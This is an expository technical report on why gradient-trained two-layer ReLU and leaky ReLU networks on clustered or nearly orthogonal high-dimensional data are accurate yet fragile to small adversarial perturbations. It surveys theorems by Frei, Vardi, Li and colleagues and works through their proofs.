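Here $\rho$ is the largest absolute inner product between two different centres, and $\Delta$ is an allowance for noise. With high probability, the inner product of two examples from different clusters is at most $\rho+\Delta$ in absolute value, and that of two different examples from the same cluster is within $\Delta$ of $d$. The condition requires the number of clusters times the largest inner product across clusters to stay below about a tenth of the squared norm of a centre. The size condition for nearly orthogonal points had the same form, with $n$ in place of $k$ and 3 in place of 10. The number of examples does not appear in the clustered condition, and examples in the same cluster may be arbitrarily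 close together.

The paper gives three settings that satisfy the assumption. The last two columns of the table leave out logarithmic factors, and the last column gives the length of the harmful perturbation when neither class is rare.

| Centres | Noise $\sigma$ | Number of clusters | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random on the sphere, $\rho\approx\sqrt d$ | $1$ | $\sqrt d$ | $d^{1/4}$ |
| Exactly orthogonal | $1/\sqrt d$ | $d$ | constant |
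| Inner products almost of order $d$ | up to $1$ | constant | $\sqrt d$ |

With only a few clusters, as in the last row, the perturbation is about as long as the distance between clusters, so that setting is relevant to accuracy rather than fragility. The settings describe how the quantities grow with $d$, but the constants are large. At $\sigma=1$, even two clusters require $d$ above a million.

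Some of the assumptions are for convenience. The centres only need roughly equal norms, and the noise can be non-Gaussian as long as it has length about $\sqrt d$ and a small component along any fixed direction, up to logarithmic factors. When there are few clusters and the centres are as close to orthogonal as random ones, the accuracy result extends to noise levels of about $d^{1/8}$.

### Accurate and fragile on new points

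Suppose the training set has $n\ge k\ln^2 d$ examples and the smaller class has a share $c$ of the clusters. Frei and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set, every KKT point of the parameter-space max-margin problem misclassifies at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of new points. They also prove that there is a vector

$$z=\eta\sum_{q=1}^k y_q\mu_q,\qquad \eta>0,\qquad \|z\|=O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{c^2k}}\right),$$

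such that for a new point $x$ with label $y$, the network's answers at $x$ and at $x-yz$ differ with probability at least $1-\epsilon$.

A robust network exists for the same data. As in the orthogonal case, it has one neuron for each cluster, with a negative bias that keeps the neuron inactive on the other clusters. Almost every new point has margin at least 1 in this network, and changing its classification takes a perturbation longer than $\sqrt d/8$. The construction works at any width of at least $k$. *Feature Averaging* (2024) uses a similar network on clustered data and obtains a robust radius of $\sqrt d/3$, about $\sqrt k$ times the radius of the network that gradient descent finds on that data.

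If $c$ stays fixed and $k$ grows with $d$, the vector $z$ is much shorter than $\sqrt d$, and the trained network is not $\sqrt d$-robust. As in the orthogonal case, the theorem holds for every width and every starting point, provided the loss falls below the threshold at some moment.

With clustered data, the vector $z$ depends only on the cluster centres, whereas for nearly orthogonal points it was a sum of training examples and so varied with the training set. An attacker who knows neither the network nor its training set could estimate the centres from a separate sample of the data, and the resulting perturbation would work against any two-layer ReLU network that gradient flow could have produced from that distribution.

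The lower bound on $n$ makes it very likely that every cluster appears in the training set. The chance of missing a given cluster is $(1-1/k)^n\le e^{-\ln^2d}=d^{-\ln d}$, which is tiny even when summed over all clusters. At $d=10{,}000$, the bound requires about 85 examples per cluster. No method can classify points from clusters absent from its training data, so the requirement cannot be much weaker, and Frei and colleagues describe it as optimal up to logarithmic factors.

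The theorem also has an upper bound on $n$, which is unusual for a result about accuracy:

$$n\;\le\;\min\left\{\sqrt{\tfrac{\delta}{3}}\;e^{d/32},\;\;\tfrac{\sqrt\delta}{3}\,d^{\ln(d)/4},\;\;\tfrac{\epsilon}{4}\,d^{\ln(d)/2}\right\}.$$

All three terms grow faster than any power of $d$. At $d=10{,}000$ and $\delta=\epsilon=0.01$, the smallest is about 54 million. The proof requires every two training examples to have nearly orthogonal noise vectors. A given pair fails this condition with probability about $d^{-\ln(d)/2}$, and there are about $n^2$ pairs, so $n$ must stay well below $d^{\ln(d)/4}$.

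A better proof could raise this limit but probably not remove it. Gaussian noise can be arbitrarily large, so with exponentially many examples some would land near the centre of a cluster with the opposite label, which amounts to having wrong labels in the training set. Every KKT point fits all of its training examples, including these, and it is hard to prove that such a network still classifies new points well. According to Frei and colleagues, every informative bound known at the time for non-linear networks that fit noisy labels required fewer examples than dimensions.

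### A linear classifier that uses every centre

A linear classifier shows where the factor $\sqrt k$ comes from. Take

$$f(x)=w\cdot x,\qquad w=\frac1d\sum_{q=1}^k y_q\mu_q,$$

and suppose for simplicity that the centres are exactly orthogonal. At a centre with label $y$ the output is exactly $y$, and the noise changes it only slightly, so $f$ classifies almost every new point correctly. Its gradient is $w$, a sum of $k$ orthogonal vectors of length $1/\sqrt d$, and therefore has length $\sqrt{k/d}$. The decision boundary is then only about $\sqrt{d/k}$ away from a typical point. Frei and colleagues offer this classifier as the intuition for their theorem.

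The robust network's output on a typical point is about 2 in size, but only one neuron is active there, and the gradient has length $4/\sqrt d$ however many clusters there are. A perturbation of length $t$ spread evenly over the $k$ centre directions has a component of length $t/\sqrt k$ along each centre. If the signs are chosen to do the most harm to the linear classifier, each component lowers that classifier's margin by $t/\sqrt{kd}$, and together they lower it by $t\sqrt{k/d}$. In the robust network, only the component along the point's own centre has any effect, as long as the other neurons stay inactive.

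For orthogonal centres with balanced labels, no linear classifier can have a margin larger than $\sqrt{d/k}$, because this $w$ solves the linear max-margin problem. A more robust classifier must therefore have a non-linear decision boundary. A ReLU network can represent one, but the theorem implies that gradient flow doesn't converge to a sufficiently robust one. The trained network may be non-linear and still be sensitive to changes along every centre, wherever the input lies.

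### What the stationarity equations force

To prove this, Frei and colleagues measure how much each cluster contributes to the neurons of each sign. For cluster $q$, define

$$A_q^+=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{cluster }q}\;\sum_{j:\,v_j>0}\lambda_i v_j^2\sigma'_{ij},\qquad A_q^-=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{cluster }q}\;\sum_{j:\,v_j<0}\lambda_i v_j^2\sigma'_{ij}.$$

These are the numbers $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ from the orthogonal proof, added up over a cluster.

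None of these totals can be very large. Let $\alpha$ be the largest of them, and suppose it is $A_r^+$ for some cluster $r$. The argument from the orthogonal proof, with clusters in place of examples, shows that $r$ must be a positive cluster. Since $\alpha>0$, at least one of its examples has a positive multiplier, and that example's margin is exactly 1. The network's output there is at least

$$\alpha\bigl(d-\Delta+1-2k(\rho+\Delta+1)\bigr)\;\ge\;\tfrac45\,\alpha\,(d-\Delta+1),$$

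and therefore $\alpha\le\frac{5}{4(d-\Delta+1)}$.

A cluster's total for neurons of its own sign cannot be very small either. Take any training example in a positive cluster $q$. Its margin is at least 1, and only positive neurons can make the output positive. The other clusters contribute at most $\tfrac18$ to the output, by the bound just derived. The rest must come from cluster $q$ itself, where inner products are at most $3d+\Delta$, so

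$$A_q^+\;\ge\;\frac{7}{8\,(3d+\Delta+1)}.$$

The same bound holds for $A_q^-$ when $q$ is a negative cluster. Since Assumption 2.2 implies $\Delta\le d/21$, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of less than 5. The positive neurons together thus give every positive cluster a similar weight, and the negative neurons do the same for every negative cluster, even if one cluster has a thousand training examples and another has only one. For neurons of the opposite sign, the proof establishes only the upper bound, which is sufficient.

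These bounds apply to sums over neurons, so they don't determine whether an individual neuron points towards a single centre or towards the average of a whole class, but the network is non-robust in either case.

The accuracy result follows quickly. A new point from a positive cluster $r$ has inner products close to $d$ with the training examples of its own cluster and at most $\rho+\Delta$ with all the others. The network's output there is at least

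$$\frac78\cdot\frac{d-\Delta+1}{3d+\Delta+1}-\frac14\;\ge\;\frac78\cdot\frac5{16}-\frac14\;=\;\frac{3}{128}.$$

This is only just positive, so the argument would have to change if the constant 10 in the assumption were much smaller. Most of the loss comes from the factor 3. At $\sigma=1$ the proof allows a training example's inner product with itself to be as large as about $3d$, while its inner product with a new point from the same cluster is about $d$. A cluster could therefore reach margin 1 on its own training examples with a weight that produces a much smaller output on new points.

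*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* recounts that researchers had mostly regarded implicit bias as beneficial because it often leads to networks that generalise well. Here the same lower bounds on the weights make the trained network both accurate and fragile. It classifies a new point correctly because the point's own cluster has enough weight, and a perturbation along all the centres changes the classification because every other cluster has enough weight too. But an accurate network need not be fragile, since the robust network also classifies almost all new points correctly.

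### Flipping the answer on a new point

The rest of the proof follows the orthogonal one. Let $u=\sum_q y_q\mu_q$ be the direction of the perturbation. The same calculation as before, with centres in place of examples, gives

$$\frac{w_j\cdot u}{v_j}\;\ge\;D\sum_i\lambda_i\sigma'_{ij},\qquad D=d-\Delta-k(\rho+\Delta),$$

for every neuron with a non-zero output weight. Under the assumption, $D$ is at least about $0.85d$. When a positive point moves along $-u$, an initial part of the move again brings all the negative neurons at least to their thresholds, and the remainder lowers the output.

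Two steps need new arguments. In the orthogonal proof, every training example has margin exactly 1, so the output before the perturbation is known. Frei and colleagues cannot rely on this, because examples in the same cluster have different noise and the network's outputs on them can differ. Some examples may have margins above 1 and so contribute nothing to the weights. Each cluster still contains at least one example with margin exactly 1, since its total would otherwise be zero. The proof instead uses the upper bound on the totals to show that the output at a typical new point is at most 2 in absolute value. To guarantee that the output falls to $-1$, the perturbation then has to lower it by 3 rather than 2.

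The other new argument concerns neurons that are inactive at the point under attack. A training example contributes nothing to a neuron that is strictly inactive there, and the orthogonal proof used this to show that the neuron's input at that example is only slightly negative. A new point does not appear in the stationarity equations, so the clustered proof compares it with the training examples in its cluster.

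Take a new point $x$ from a positive cluster, and suppose that some negative neuron has an input at $x$ below

$$-(2\Delta+\rho+1)\,|v_j|\sum_i\lambda_i\sigma'_{ij}.$$

Suppose a negative neuron is far below its threshold at $x$. Moving from $x$ to a training example in the same cluster changes only the noise, which is nearly orthogonal to the examples that make up the neuron's weights. The one exception is that the training example's own noise can have a large inner product with the example itself. But that example is positive and the neuron is negative, so this only lowers the neuron's input further. The neuron is therefore inactive on every training example in the cluster, and the cluster contributes nothing to its weights. Its input at $x$ then comes only from the other clusters, whose inner products with $x$ are too small to make it so negative. This is a contradiction, so no negative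 neuron is far below its threshold at $x$, and a short initial move along $-u$ is enough to bring them all to their thresholds.

From there the output falls by at least $D\sum_qA_q^-$ for each unit of $\eta$. At least $ck$ clusters are negative, and each has a total $A_q^-$ of order $1/d$, so the required $\eta$ is of order $1/(ck)$. Since $u$ has length of order $\sqrt{kd}$, $\eta u$ has length of order $\sqrt d/(c\sqrt k)$, as in the theorem. The bound improves with $k$ for the same reason as in the linear classifier.

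The constants are again loose. With balanced classes, the values of $\eta$ in the proof give a perturbation length of at least about $18\sqrt{d/k}$, even when $d$ is very large and the inner products between clusters are very small. This is below the robust network's $\sqrt d/8$ only with more than about 20,000 clusters. For orthogonal centres without noise, the exact KKT network from the previous section shows that $2\sqrt{d/k}$ can be enough. Frei and colleagues report no experiments, so their paper does not show how long the perturbation must be in networks trained on clustered data.

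As $\sigma$ goes to zero, every example approaches its centre. In the limit, a training set with at least $k\ln^2 d$ examples contains every possible input with high probability, so robustness on new points is the same as robustness on training points. The theorem then reduces to that of Vardi and colleagues, except that its assumption has a stricter constant.

### The nearest-neighbour rule

The robust network's weights come directly from the cluster centres, which are not available to a training method. This weakens the comparison, because someone could object that no method can find a robust classifier from the training examples alone.

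The one-nearest-neighbour rule, which Frei and colleagues use as a contrast, answers this objection. It uses only the training set, giving each input the label of the closest training example. If $\sigma=1/\sqrt d$, every example lies within a distance of order 1 from its centre. Two examples from the same cluster are then about $\sqrt2$ apart, while two from different clusters with orthogonal centres are about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, so the closest training example to a new point almost always belongs to the right cluster. To change the label the rule assigns, a perturbation must move the point about halfway to an example of the other class, a distance of about $\sqrt{d/2}$, or 71 at $d=10{,}000$. A perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ is enough to change the trained network's classification.

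Both classifiers fit the training set perfectly and make almost no errors on new points, so training and test accuracy don't distinguish them. The trained network can have any number of neurons, including far more than it would need to closely approximate the nearest-neighbour rule on these data.

Frei and colleagues make the comparison for tight clusters, but for orthogonal centres it also holds at $\sigma=1$. The squared distance between two examples is then about $2d$ within a cluster and about $4d$ across clusters. The points that are equally far from an example $a$ of the right cluster and an example $b$ of a wrong one form a hyperplane, and its distance from a new point $x$ is

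$$\frac{\|x-b\|^2-\|x-a\|^2}{2\|a-b\|}\;\approx\;\frac{4d-2d}{2\cdot2\sqrt d}\;=\;\frac{\sqrt d}{2}.$$

The nearest-neighbour rule therefore stays accurate and robust even when the noise has the same norm as the cluster centres, provided $d$ is large enough for the approximations to hold.

### Linear separability

The main limitation Frei and colleagues point out is that their data are linearly separable. Assumption 2.2 keeps the number of clusters below a tenth of the dimension. Under this assumption, the sign of $u\cdot x$ gives the correct label for all but a tiny fraction of new points. A network without a hidden layer could therefore solve the task, and $u$ points in the same direction as the perturbation that flips the trained network's predictions.

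Even so, the accuracy result is not trivial, because a wide ReLU network can fit the training set in many ways, and for some other data distributions gradient descent is known to fit the training data and still do badly on new points. The result rules this out for clustered data, even when training includes no explicit penalty on the size of the weights. Frei and colleagues ask whether, for linearly separable data without clusters, every KKT network does at least as well on new points as the max-margin linear classifier.

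They conjecture that their results still hold with many more clusters, enough that no linear classifier fits the labels. The intuition from the linear classifier would then no longer apply directly, because the classifier given by the sum of all the centres would get many points wrong. The proof would also need a new idea, because it treats the influence of all the other clusters as a small error, and with many more clusters that error could be as large as the contribution of a point's own cluster.

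## Leaky ReLU networks and linear decision boundaries

Much of both fragility proofs deals with inactive neurons. A leaky ReLU neuron is never fully inactive, because its activation $\phi(z)=\max(z,\gamma z)$, with a fixed slope $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, multiplies negative inputs by $\gamma$ instead of setting them to zero. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, prove that with this activation, training on nearly orthogonal points converges to a network whose decision boundary is a hyperplane. The robustness radius at a point is then its distance to that hyperplane.

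### The theorem

The network is

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\phi(w_j\cdot x),\qquad a_j=\pm\frac1{\sqrt m}.$$

It has no biases, and training changes only the weight vectors $w_j$, while the output weights $a_j$ keep their initial values. The network is still homogeneous, so gradient flow again converges to a KKT point, now of the problem that minimises the norm of the $w_j$ alone. For inputs of norm $\sqrt d$, the theorem assumes

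$$n\rho\;\le\;\frac{\gamma^3}{3}\,d .$$

The labels may be arbitrary, and one class may be rare. Apart from terms that come from the biases, this condition is the ReLU theorem's size condition for the same kind of data, made stricter by the factor $\gamma^3$. Small slopes therefore greatly reduce the permitted number of examples, by a factor of 1,000 at $\gamma=0.1$. For Gaussian inputs, the condition allows $n$ up to order $\gamma^3\sqrt{d/\log n}$. Exactly orthogonal points satisfy it for every $\gamma$.

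Under this assumption, every training example has margin exactly 1 at a KKT point. All neurons with a positive output weight share the same weight vector $w_+$, and all neurons with a negative output weight share the same vector $w_-$, so the weight matrix has rank at most 2 however wide the network is. The only KKT point is the global optimum of the max-margin problem. This result is unusually strong, since KKT points of ReLU networks can be far from optimal. Frei and colleagues also prove that gradient flow reaches a loss below the threshold from any starting point, which the ReLU theorems have to assume.

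The hyperplane's smallest distance to a training example is at least $(\kappa+\gamma)/2$ times the largest that any hyperplane through the origin can achieve, where $\kappa$ is the square root of the ratio of the smaller group of neurons to the larger, by size. When the groups are equal in size and $\gamma$ is near 1, the hyperplane nearly coincides with the one that maximizes this distance. The paper also gives a three-point example in which the two differ.

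### Why the boundary is linear

For exactly orthogonal points one can derive the boundary in a few lines. The stationarity equation for neuron $j$ is

$$w_j=a_j\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda_i\,y_i\,\phi'_{ij}\,x_i,$$

as for plain ReLU without biases, except that the slope $\phi'_{ij}$ is $\gamma$ instead of 0 for a negative input and at least $\gamma$ on the hinge. Taking the inner product with $x_i$ leaves a single term:

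$$w_j\cdot x_i=a_j\,\lambda_i\,y_i\,\phi'_{ij}\,d .$$

If $\lambda_i$ were zero, every neuron would have input 0 at $x_i$ and the network would output 0 there, but the margin has to be at least 1. So $\lambda_i>0$. Since $\phi'_{ij}$ is positive too, $w_j\cdot x_i$ has the sign of $a_jy_i$. A positive neuron therefore has slope 1 on every positive example and $\gamma$ on every negative one, and a negative neuron has the reverse. That fixes all the slopes and leaves two weight vectors:

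$$w_+=\frac1{\sqrt m}\Bigl(\sum_{y_i=1}\lambda_ix_i-\gamma\sum_{y_i=-1}\lambda_ix_i\Bigr),\qquad
w_-=\frac1{\sqrt m}\Bigl(\sum_{y_i=-1}\lambda_ix_i-\gamma\sum_{y_i=1}\lambda_ix_i\Bigr).$$

Now let $m_+$ and $m_-$ be the numbers of positive and negative neurons. Leaky ReLU is positively homogeneous, meaning that $\phi(az)=a\phi(z)$ for $a>0$, so the network is

$$f(x)=\phi(p\cdot x)-\phi(q\cdot x),\qquad p=\frac{m_+}{\sqrt m}w_+,\quad q=\frac{m_-}{\sqrt m}w_- .$$

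Because $\phi$ is strictly increasing, $f(x)$ is positive exactly when $p\cdot x>q\cdot x$. The boundary is the hyperplane $(p-q)\cdot x=0$, although $f$ itself is not linear. If half the neurons have each sign,

$$p-q=\frac{1+\gamma}2\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda_i\,y_i\,x_i .$$

With unequal groups the two classes get different factors in this sum.

When the points are only nearly orthogonal, taking the inner product with $x_i$ leaves small terms from the other examples. Frei and colleagues show that every multiplier lies between $\frac1{2d}$ and $\frac3{2\gamma^2d}$. Ignoring the common factor $1/\sqrt m$, the term from $x_i$ itself is therefore larger than $\gamma/2$, and the other terms add up to less than $\frac{3n\rho}{2\gamma^2d}\le\gamma/2$. The signs are the same as before, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. This step is why the assumption contains $\gamma^3$.

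With plain ReLU the slope can be zero, so different positive neurons may respond to different positive examples and the argument fails. Frei and colleagues conjecture that the boundary itself may not be linear in this case. *Towards Understanding Learning in Neural Networks with Linear Teachers* (2021) compares the two activations in a two-neuron network with weight vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and opposite output signs. The leaky network's boundary is a straight line, while the ReLU network outputs zero on a quarter of the plane.

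### The distance to the boundary

With half the neurons of each sign and exactly orthogonal points, the condition that every margin equals 1 gives $\lambda_i=\frac{2}{(1+\gamma^2)d}$ for every example. The multipliers are equal, so the boundary is perpendicular to $u=\sum_iy_ix_i$, the same direction that flips the ReLU networks. The robustness radius at every training point is therefore the same as for the two-neuron ReLU network with balanced classes:

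$$\frac{|u\cdot x_i|}{\|u\|}=\frac{d}{\sqrt{nd}}=\sqrt{\frac dn}.$$

The nearest-neighbour rule has a radius of $\sqrt{d/2}$, half the distance between two orthogonal points. For $d=1000$ and $n=100$, this is about 22.4, while the network's radius is about 3.2. The slope $\gamma$ does not appear in the result, so a leakier network is no more robust here.

The equal multipliers matter less than one might think, because no hyperplane through the origin does much better. Suppose such a hyperplane, with unit normal $e$, classifies every training example correctly. Its average distance from the examples is

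$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^ny_i\,x_i\cdot e=\frac{u\cdot e}n\le\frac{\|u\|}n\le\sqrt{\frac dn+\rho}.$$

Under the theorem's assumption, this is less than $1.16\sqrt{d/n}$ for any slope, class balance or split of the neurons. Individual examples can be farther away than average, but most cannot be much farther.

To blame training for this, one needs a sturdier leaky ReLU network, and one exists once the neurons have biases. Two leaky neurons can reproduce a ReLU neuron, since

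$$\max(0,z)=\frac{\phi(z)+\gamma\,\phi(-z)}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

A network of $2n$ leaky neurons can copy the robust ReLU network for orthogonal points, whose radius is at least $\sqrt d/2$, or 15.8 when $d=1{,}000$. Training still produces a linear boundary when the neurons have biases, provided that $n(\rho+1)\le\gamma^3(d+1)/3$, because a bias is the weight on an extra input coordinate that always equals 1. For 100 orthogonal points in 1,000 dimensions, this condition requires $\gamma$ to be at least 0.67. If the classes are balanced and the groups of neurons are equal, the boundary's bias cancels and the radius is again $\sqrt{d/n}$.

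Frei and colleagues prove that the boundary is linear. The radius $\sqrt{d/n}$, the bound on the average distance and the comparison with a more robust network are consequences that this report draws from their theorem, and they don't appear in the paper. Frei and colleagues' results concern rank, margins and the boundary, and they write that the fragility results of Vardi and colleagues have no "clear implications" for their setting. The fragility theorems of the two previous sections, for nearly orthogonal points and for clusters, are about plain ReLU networks. *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network* (2023) likewise lists the work on linear boundaries and the work on adversarial examples under separate headings.

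The network is fragile because it fits many nearly orthogonal points with a single hyperplane. A linear boundary can be robust on other data. For example, if the data form two tight clusters around $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with opposite labels, the hyperplane perpendicular to $\mu$ is as robust as any classifier can be.

### Finite steps

Real training takes steps of finite size, which makes its limit harder to analyse. For gradient descent, Frei and colleagues replace the leaky ReLU with a smooth approximation, which is generally not homogeneous, so the KKT theorem no longer applies. They instead track the stable rank of the weight matrix, which is its squared Frobenius norm divided by its squared spectral norm. Unlike the rank, the stable rank changes little when many tiny components are added. For a small random initialisation, a small enough step size and nearly orthogonal data, they prove that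 the stable rank falls from the order of $\min(m,d)$ to at most a constant after one step and then stays bounded. The logistic loss goes to zero at least as fast as $1/\sqrt t$ after $t$ steps.

Low stable rank is a weaker property than a linear boundary, since a network with only two distinct weight vectors can have a bent one. This theorem therefore does not imply the radius computed above. The experiments also measure rank, not robustness. Frei and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 512 neurons and biases on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images. With TensorFlow's default initialisation, the stable rank never fell below 74 in a million steps. With an initialisation 50 times smaller, it dropped quickly to 3.25 and rose again only when the network began to overfit. Accuracy was almost the same in both cases, so you can't tell from a trained network's accuracy whether its weights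 have low rank.

Kou and colleagues (2023) proved similar results for leaky ReLU and plain ReLU without smoothing. According to *Directional Convergence, Benign Overfitting of Gradient Descent* (Hashimoto, 2025), their analysis requires nearly orthogonal data and equal numbers of positive and negative neurons, and it doesn't establish that the direction of the weights converges. Hashimoto proves this convergence for unsmoothed leaky ReLU with the exponential loss and a fixed step size. The limit solves the same convex problem for $w_+$ and $w_-$ as under gradient flow, and its decision boundary is linear. The calculations of the previous subsection then also apply to finite steps, provided that the steps are small and the initial weights are even smaller, so that one step gives every neuron the right sign on every example. The theorem also covers some data that are far from orthogonal, as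 long as $y_ix_i$ and $y_kx_k$ have a non-negative inner product for every pair of examples.

For plain ReLU networks trained with finite steps, *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks* (2025) shows that, late in training, if the normalised margin has a positive limit, every limit point of the weights' direction is a KKT direction. Vardi and colleagues proved that every KKT point is fragile on nearly orthogonal data. Together, the two theorems imply that each limit point would be fragile under these assumptions, even if the direction never converged.

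### Noisy labels and new points

The multiplier-weighted sum also determines what happens when some labels are wrong. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) show that every example enters the sum with a positive weight. For nearly orthogonal points of equal norm, the largest weight is at most about $1/\gamma^2$ times the smallest. The boundary is therefore close to the one given by a plain average of the labelled examples. For the two data models they study, such an average fits every flipped label and still classifies new points almost as well as the label noise permits. They allow up to a fraction $0.49\gamma^2$ of the labels to be flipped, or about 12% at $\gamma=0.5$. One of the models is clustered, but its cluster centres are much shorter than the noise vectors, whereas the clustered fragility theorem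 allows the two to have similar lengths.

These are results about accuracy, but the same average also gives the robustness on new points. Take two clusters, at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with opposite correct labels and standard Gaussian noise. If all weights are equal, $u$ is $n\mu$ plus a sum of $n$ noise vectors, which has length about $\sqrt{nd}$. A typical new point then lies at distance about

$$\frac{\sqrt n\,\|\mu\|^2}{\sqrt{n\|\mu\|^2+d}}$$

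from the boundary. The hyperplane perpendicular to $\mu$ is about $\|\mu\|$ away. With $d=10^8$, $n=100$ and $\|\mu\|=100$, the two distances are about 10 and 100. Noise displaces a point by only about 1 in the direction that matters, so both classifiers make almost no errors, but the trained one is ten times easier to fool. The noise vectors that let it fit individual examples, including wrongly labelled ones, make up nearly all of $u$.

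This disadvantage shrinks once $n\|\mu\|^2$ exceeds $d$, where the data are no longer nearly orthogonal and the distance approaches $\|\mu\|$. Hashimoto's error bound for correctly labelled Gaussian clusters holds both below and above this threshold, and its exponent is the square of this distance, up to a constant. *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* also drops the near-orthogonality assumption and needs a dimension only proportional to $n$, for networks trained with the hinge loss. Like Hashimoto's bound, its result concerns accuracy rather than robustness.

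On other data, a linear boundary also lowers accuracy. Frei and colleagues (2022) consider four clusters centered at $\pm\mu_1$ and $\pm\mu_2$, with $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ orthogonal, where the label depends on which of the two axes a point lies near. In high enough dimension, the noise makes the training points nearly orthogonal, and gradient flow fits them all. The limiting network still has a linear boundary, and every linear classifier gets half of the new points wrong.

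## Feature averaging along the training path

The theorems about KKT points do not establish which fragile network training reaches or how many steps it takes. The proof for clustered data also does not show whether an individual neuron points towards a single cluster centre or a mixture of several.

In *Feature Averaging*, Binghui Li, Zhixuan Pan, Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li answer these questions for one kind of clustered data by following gradient descent step by step from a random start. Lyu and Jian Li had earlier proved most of the theorem about where gradient flow converges. The paper appeared online in October 2024 and at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. Its main theorem shows that after a finite number of steps, each neuron's weight vector is close to a multiple of the sum of its own class's cluster centres. The proof also shows that training fits the data, which the KKT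 theorems for ReLU networks have to assume, but it requires the starting weights to be very small.

### The setting

The data follow the earlier clustered model, with noise of standard deviation 1 and exactly orthogonal cluster centres. The classes are nearly balanced, meaning the ratio of their cluster counts stays below a constant.

The network has $m$ neurons with biases. Half of them have output weight $2/m$ and half have $-2/m$. Gradient descent trains only the weight vectors and biases of the hidden layer, using the logistic loss averaged over the examples. The starting weights and biases are independent Gaussians with mean zero.

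| Quantity | Condition, up to constants |
|---|---|
| Input dimension $d$ | at least $k^{10}$ |
| Training examples $n$ | between $k^7$ and $e^{\ln^2 d}$ |
| Width $m$ | proportional to $k$ |
| Step size $s$ | at most $1/d^2$ |
| Variance of the starting weights and biases | at most $s/k^5$ |
| Number of steps | between $1/s$ and about $e^{\sqrt k}$ |

The network is wide enough to have one neuron for each cluster, so a robust network of the same size exists.

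These conditions are extreme. If all the constants are 1, ten clusters already require $10^{10}$ dimensions and ten million examples. The number of steps must be at least $d^2$, and so at least $k^{20}$, but $e^{\sqrt k}$ exceeds $k^{20}$ only when $k$, the number of clusters, is more than about 46,000. Li and colleagues chose the conditions to simplify their calculations and say that these conditions may not be the tightest possible. The theorem describes a limit far beyond the size of any real data set, and only experiments can show whether the same thing happens at ordinary sizes.

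### What each neuron learns

With probability approaching 1, at every step in the allowed range there is a number $\lambda$, bounded below by a positive constant, such that every positive neuron satisfies

$$\Bigl\|\,w_j-\frac{\lambda}{d}\sum_{q:\,y_q=1}\mu_q\Bigr\|=o\!\left(\frac1{\sqrt d}\right).$$

The same holds for every negative neuron and the negative centres, and all biases are close to zero. Each centre contributes a vector of length $\lambda/\sqrt d$ to the sum, and the permitted error is much smaller. So no neuron can leave out a centre of its class or give one centre much more weight than another. By contrast, the KKT proof for clustered data allowed the total weights of two clusters to differ by a factor of almost 5.

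The whole network is then close to $\lambda$ times the function

$$f(x)=\max\Bigl(0,\;\frac1d\sum_{q:\,y_q=1}\mu_q\cdot x\Bigr)-\max\Bigl(0,\;\frac1d\sum_{q:\,y_q=-1}\mu_q\cdot x\Bigr).$$

Min and Vidal had conjectured in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* that gradient flow from a small initialization converges to this function on similar data. Li and colleagues prove this for their setting, in the sense that the difference between the network and a multiple of $f$ goes to zero on all inputs of norm $\sqrt d$. The conjecture differs from their setting in that training also changes the output weights.

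Unlike $f$, the exact KKT network for orthogonal points with balanced classes has neurons that also give weight to the centres of the other class, with the opposite sign. Repeating the earlier calculation with $k$ centres in $d$ dimensions shows that this weight is $k/(2d+k)$ times the weight of the neuron's own centres. This ratio is one third when $k=d$, but only 0.0016 for ten centres in 3,072 dimensions. The KKT network and the feature-averaging network are therefore almost the same when there are far fewer clusters than dimensions, and there is no sign that longer training would undo the averaging.

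The function $f$ changes its answer at a cluster centre once a perturbation along $\sum_q y_q\mu_q$ is longer than $\sqrt{d/k}$. To flip the trained network's answer on almost every new point, Li and colleagues use a somewhat longer perturbation in this direction,

$$z=\frac{2}{ck}\sum_{q=1}^k y_q\mu_q,\qquad \|z\|=\frac2c\sqrt{\frac dk},$$

where $c$ is again the smaller class's share of the clusters. With balanced classes its length is $4\sqrt{d/k}$. At a new positive point, every positive neuron has an input of about $\lambda$. Subtracting $z$ lowers this input by at least about $2\lambda$, because each positive centre contributes $2\lambda/(ck)$ and there are at least $ck$ of them. The positive neurons all switch off, the negative ones switch on, and the output becomes negative.

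### Why the clusters grow together

Every gradient step adds multiples of training examples to a neuron's weight vector. Since each example is a cluster centre plus a noise vector $\xi_i$, one can write the weight vector at any time as

$$w_j=w_j^{\text{start}}+\sum_{q=1}^k\beta_{jq}\,\frac{\mu_q}{d}+\sum_{i=1}^n\nu_{ji}\,\frac{\xi_i}{\|\xi_i\|^2}.$$

The coefficient $\beta_{jq}$ is roughly the neuron's input at centre $q$. For a positive neuron and a positive cluster, each step raises it by

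$$\frac{2sd}{nm}\sum_i g_i,\qquad g_i=\frac1{1+e^{M_i}},$$

where $M_i$ is the margin of example $i$ and the sum runs over the examples of the cluster on which the neuron is active. The number $g_i$ is the slope of the logistic loss, so examples with large margins contribute little.

Only one example contributes to the growth of each noise coefficient $\nu_{ji}$, while about $n/k$ examples push $\beta_{jq}$ in the same direction. The centre coefficients therefore grow about $n/k$ times as fast, and the network learns the centres long before it could memorise the noise of individual examples.

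At the start of training, the outputs are almost zero and every $g_i$ is close to $\tfrac12$. The noise vectors are about as long as the cluster centres, so a neuron that is inactive at a centre is still active on some of the examples around it. In its first step, a positive neuron therefore moves towards every positive centre and away from every negative one. If its initial weights are small enough, this step makes it active on all positive examples. Without noise, a neuron initially inactive at a centre would receive no gradient from that cluster.

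The stated condition on the starting variance seems too weak for this argument. At the largest variance it allows, a neuron's starting inputs are typically about $\sqrt{2sd/k^5}$ in size, and the first step changes them by at most about $sd/(km)$. With $s\le1/d^2$, this change is far too small to activate the neuron. The argument works with a smaller starting variance, which the condition allows but does not require.

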